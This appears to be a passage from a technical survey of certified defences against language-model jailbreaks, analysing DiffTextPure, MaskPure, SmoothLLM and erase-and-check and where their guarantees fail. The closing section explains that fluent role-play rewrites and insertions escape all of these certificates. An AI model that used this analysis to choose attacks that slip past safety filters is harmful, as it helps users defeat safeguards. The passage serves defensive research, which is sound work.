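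### What is left after masking 90% of a prompt

Masking 90% of the drug question from the toy example leaves one of its ten tokens on average. "Nitisinone" stays visible 10% of the time, and "grapefruit" and "nitisinone" both stay visible only 1% of the time. No restorer could recover the question from so little text, so the target model would nearly always answer a different question.

Such heavy masking also makes a measured safety of 0.95 hard to reach. Suppose a request is harmful only because of two words, an action and a target. Even if a detector flags the request whenever it can see either word, both are hidden 81% of the time, so it flags at most 19% of the copies. The request would need at least 29 such words for the detector to flag 95% of them. A system could also reach 95% by refusing nearly blank prompts, but it would then refuse almost everyone.

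Classifying news by topic is much easier, because a single visible word such as "quarterback" can reveal the topic. Gietz and Kalita cite an earlier defence, RanMASK, that masked 90% of the words in news items, still labelled 91.1% of the items correctly, and had a median certificate of five changed words. This is a good result for a classifier, but masking that many words can hide what a user asked a chatbot.

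### DiffTextPure's certificates

Chen and colleagues calculate their certificates by treating the worst case as a knapsack problem, the problem of filling a bag of fixed capacity with items of different weights and values. Each possible corrupted text z is an item. Its weight is the probability that corruption turns the original prompt into z, and its value is the probability that corruption turns the attacked prompt into z. A detector with measured safety s(x) flags texts whose total weight is s(x), so s(x) is the bag's capacity. The worst such detector flags the texts with the smallest total value. The calculation finds them by adding texts in order of value divided by weight, lowest first, until the bag is full.

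With masks, this gives the same bound as before. Any text that shows one of the changed tokens has no value, because the attacked prompt could never produce it, and such texts have a total weight of 1 − βᵈ. Every other text has a value equal to its weight. The bag fills with the worthless texts first, so only the remaining s(x) − (1 − βᵈ) adds value. Some conceivable detector attains this bound exactly, so no one can prove a better one from s(x) alone.

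Replacing tokens at random gives a tighter bound for the same s(x) and β, because corruption can then turn any prompt into any other text of the same length, so no item has zero value. In the extreme case, a detector that flags every corrupted text must also flag every corrupted version of the attacked prompt. The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and with about 50,000 tokens the two bounds are almost equal.

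The published certificates cover a safety detector placed behind the purifier, not the chatbot's answers. Chen and colleagues used a million corrupted copies of each of 50 harmful requests to estimate s(x), and took a lower limit with 99% confidence. At β = 0.1, these are the average numbers of changes anywhere in the request that the certificates cover:

| Type of corruption | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Estimated limit |
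|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks (tokens) | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Random replacement (tokens) | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| SmoothLLM (characters) | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

The last column is the researchers' estimate of how many changes a request can take before it might stop being harmful. Most of the requests are short, and changing about three tokens is enough to remove the harmful meaning. A detector certified beyond that point would have to flag requests that had become harmless. GPT-4o's certificates are therefore nearly as large as one could want for these requests.

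However, the certified sizes depend on a very low threshold. The detector treats a prompt as harmful if at least 4.6 in 100,000 of its corrupted copies look harmful. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six representative cases with a threshold of 0.1, the average certified size fell to zero. This follows from the masking formula, because at β = 0.1 one changed token can lower safety by 0.9, so even a perfect detector can guarantee no more than 0.1.

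The low threshold also makes the guarantee hard to use. For an attack of the largest certified size, it may guarantee only that the detector will flag about one corrupted copy in 22,000. A service that purifies each prompt once, as DiffTextPure normally does, would get almost no protection from this guarantee. To apply the threshold properly, the service would have to run the detector tens of thousands of times on every message.

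Chen and colleagues also certified a Llama-3-8B detector against changes at the end of a prompt. They added padding at the end and corrupted everything after the first ten tokens with β = 0.25. The average certificate covered 6.57 changed tokens with masks and 6.41 with random replacement. Raising β to 0.5 increased these to 12.35 and 11.47. At β = 1, the certificate is infinite because nothing after the first ten tokens reaches the detector intact, but the detector would also miss any later words that made the request harmless.

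At the default setting, these sizes fall well short of the 20-token suffixes in the attack experiments. For suffixes of that length, the attacks show that DiffTextPure's robustness is at most 80% to 88%, while the certificates don't show that it is above zero. The two figures describe slightly different systems, a chatbot and a detector, but the gap is too wide for this difference to matter much.

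Longer requests contain more evidence of harm, which could make them easier to certify. Repeating each request five times raised the estimated limit from about 2 changed tokens to 14.6, but the certificate for random replacement at β = 0.25 reached only 6.6. Chen and colleagues attribute most of this gap to corrupting every token at the same rate, regardless of its importance.

### MaskPure's theorem

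MaskPure masks a fixed number of words rather than masking each one independently. If a text has j words and k stay visible, the probability that at least one of d changed words is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(j − d, k) / C(j, k)

where C(j, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from j. Gietz and Kalita prove that the probability of the correct label falls by at most b · Δ, where b is the classifier's accuracy on the clean text when at least one of those positions is visible. The argument is the same as for independent masking. When the masks hide every changed word, both texts look identical and the restorer fills them in identically.

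In a 40-word news item with 60% of the words masked, one changed word gives Δ = 0.4. If the classifier is right 95% of the time whichever words are visible, its accuracy stays above 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.57, so the correct label still has a majority. With two changed words, the lower bound falls to 0.34, which is too low to certify the label.

The paper reports a median certificate of one word when MaskPure masks 10% to 50% of the text, and two words at 60% or 70%. These counts appear to be one too high. At 10% masking, a changed word is visible 90% of the time, so the theorem can't guarantee that the classifier is right more than 10% of the time. The certificates are also approximate, because Gietz and Kalita estimate b with the classifier's overall accuracy.

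### SmoothLLM's instability assumption

SmoothLLM's guarantee covers longer suffixes but depends on an assumption about the attack. The suffix must be k-unstable, which means that the attack works if fewer than k of its characters change and fails if k or more do. From this, one can calculate the probability α that a single altered copy defeats the attack. With N copies and a majority vote, the probability that the defence succeeds is

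Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

If α is 0.8 and the system makes ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time.

The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which 95 belonged to the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters alters 16, about nine of them in the suffix on average. If k is 5, one altered copy defeats the attack about 99% of the time, but if k is 17, sixteen changes are never enough and the guarantee is zero. A defender doesn't know k for a new suffix, and an adaptive attacker has an incentive to look for one with a higher k.

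Changing more characters makes ordinary answers worse. Even with only 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of practical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The assumption is also too simple, because in the experiments attack success fell gradually as more characters changed, with no single cut-off that applied to every suffix. The formula is a reasonable guide to choosing settings for known attacks, but it isn't a certificate in the same sense as the masking bound, which requires no assumption about how the attack works.

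### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check can give a much stronger guarantee against suffixes. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, the defender can check the full prompt and the 20 versions made by deleting one to 20 tokens from the end. One of these 21 versions must be the original request. The system blocks the prompt if the safety filter flags any version, so if the filter flags the original request, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through.

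The guarantee is therefore as good as the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. Chen and colleagues relate the method to their own certificates at β close to 1, where corruption removes nearly all of the text and one harmful-looking version is enough to flag the prompt.

Checking many versions also creates more chances for a false alarm. "How can I shoot my neighbour's wedding in low light?" is a question about photography, but deleting the end of it leaves "How can I shoot my neighbour". If each of the 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real rate would probably be lower, because the versions are similar and false alarms would tend to occur on the same prompts.

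The number of checks also grows with the length of the prompt and the range of attacks the defender wants to cover. For insertions scattered through the text, the defender has to try every combination of deletions. Covering up to five inserted tokens in a 100-token prompt would take about 79 million checks.

### Why a fluent rewrite is outside every guarantee

All of these guarantees require the attacked prompt to stay close to a plain harmful request, or to contain one. A role-play jailbreak doesn't have to do either. An attacker can write a 200-token story from scratch, so there may be no original request of the same length to compare it with. Even if there were, nearly every token would differ, and at β = 0.9 the chance of masking 200 differences at once is less than one in a billion.

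The certificates for masking and random replacement compare texts position by position. Adding "please" at the start of a request shifts every later token, so almost all of them can count as changes. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover insertions or deletions.

Erase-and-check handles insertions, but only if the harmful request appears word for word, so that deleting the rest exposes it. In the audit of fluent attacks, deleting up to half of the prompt made no difference. SmoothLLM's guarantee applies only if the attack depends on a suffix that stops working when a few characters change. A readable story may have no suffix and still make sense with a few typos.

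A certificate for fluent attacks would have to measure distance by meaning instead of counting tokens. It would also have to distinguish small edits that disguise a harmful request from those that make it harmless. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning and corrupting important words less often than others, but they say nobody yet has a practical way to calculate tight guarantees when the corruption depends on the text.
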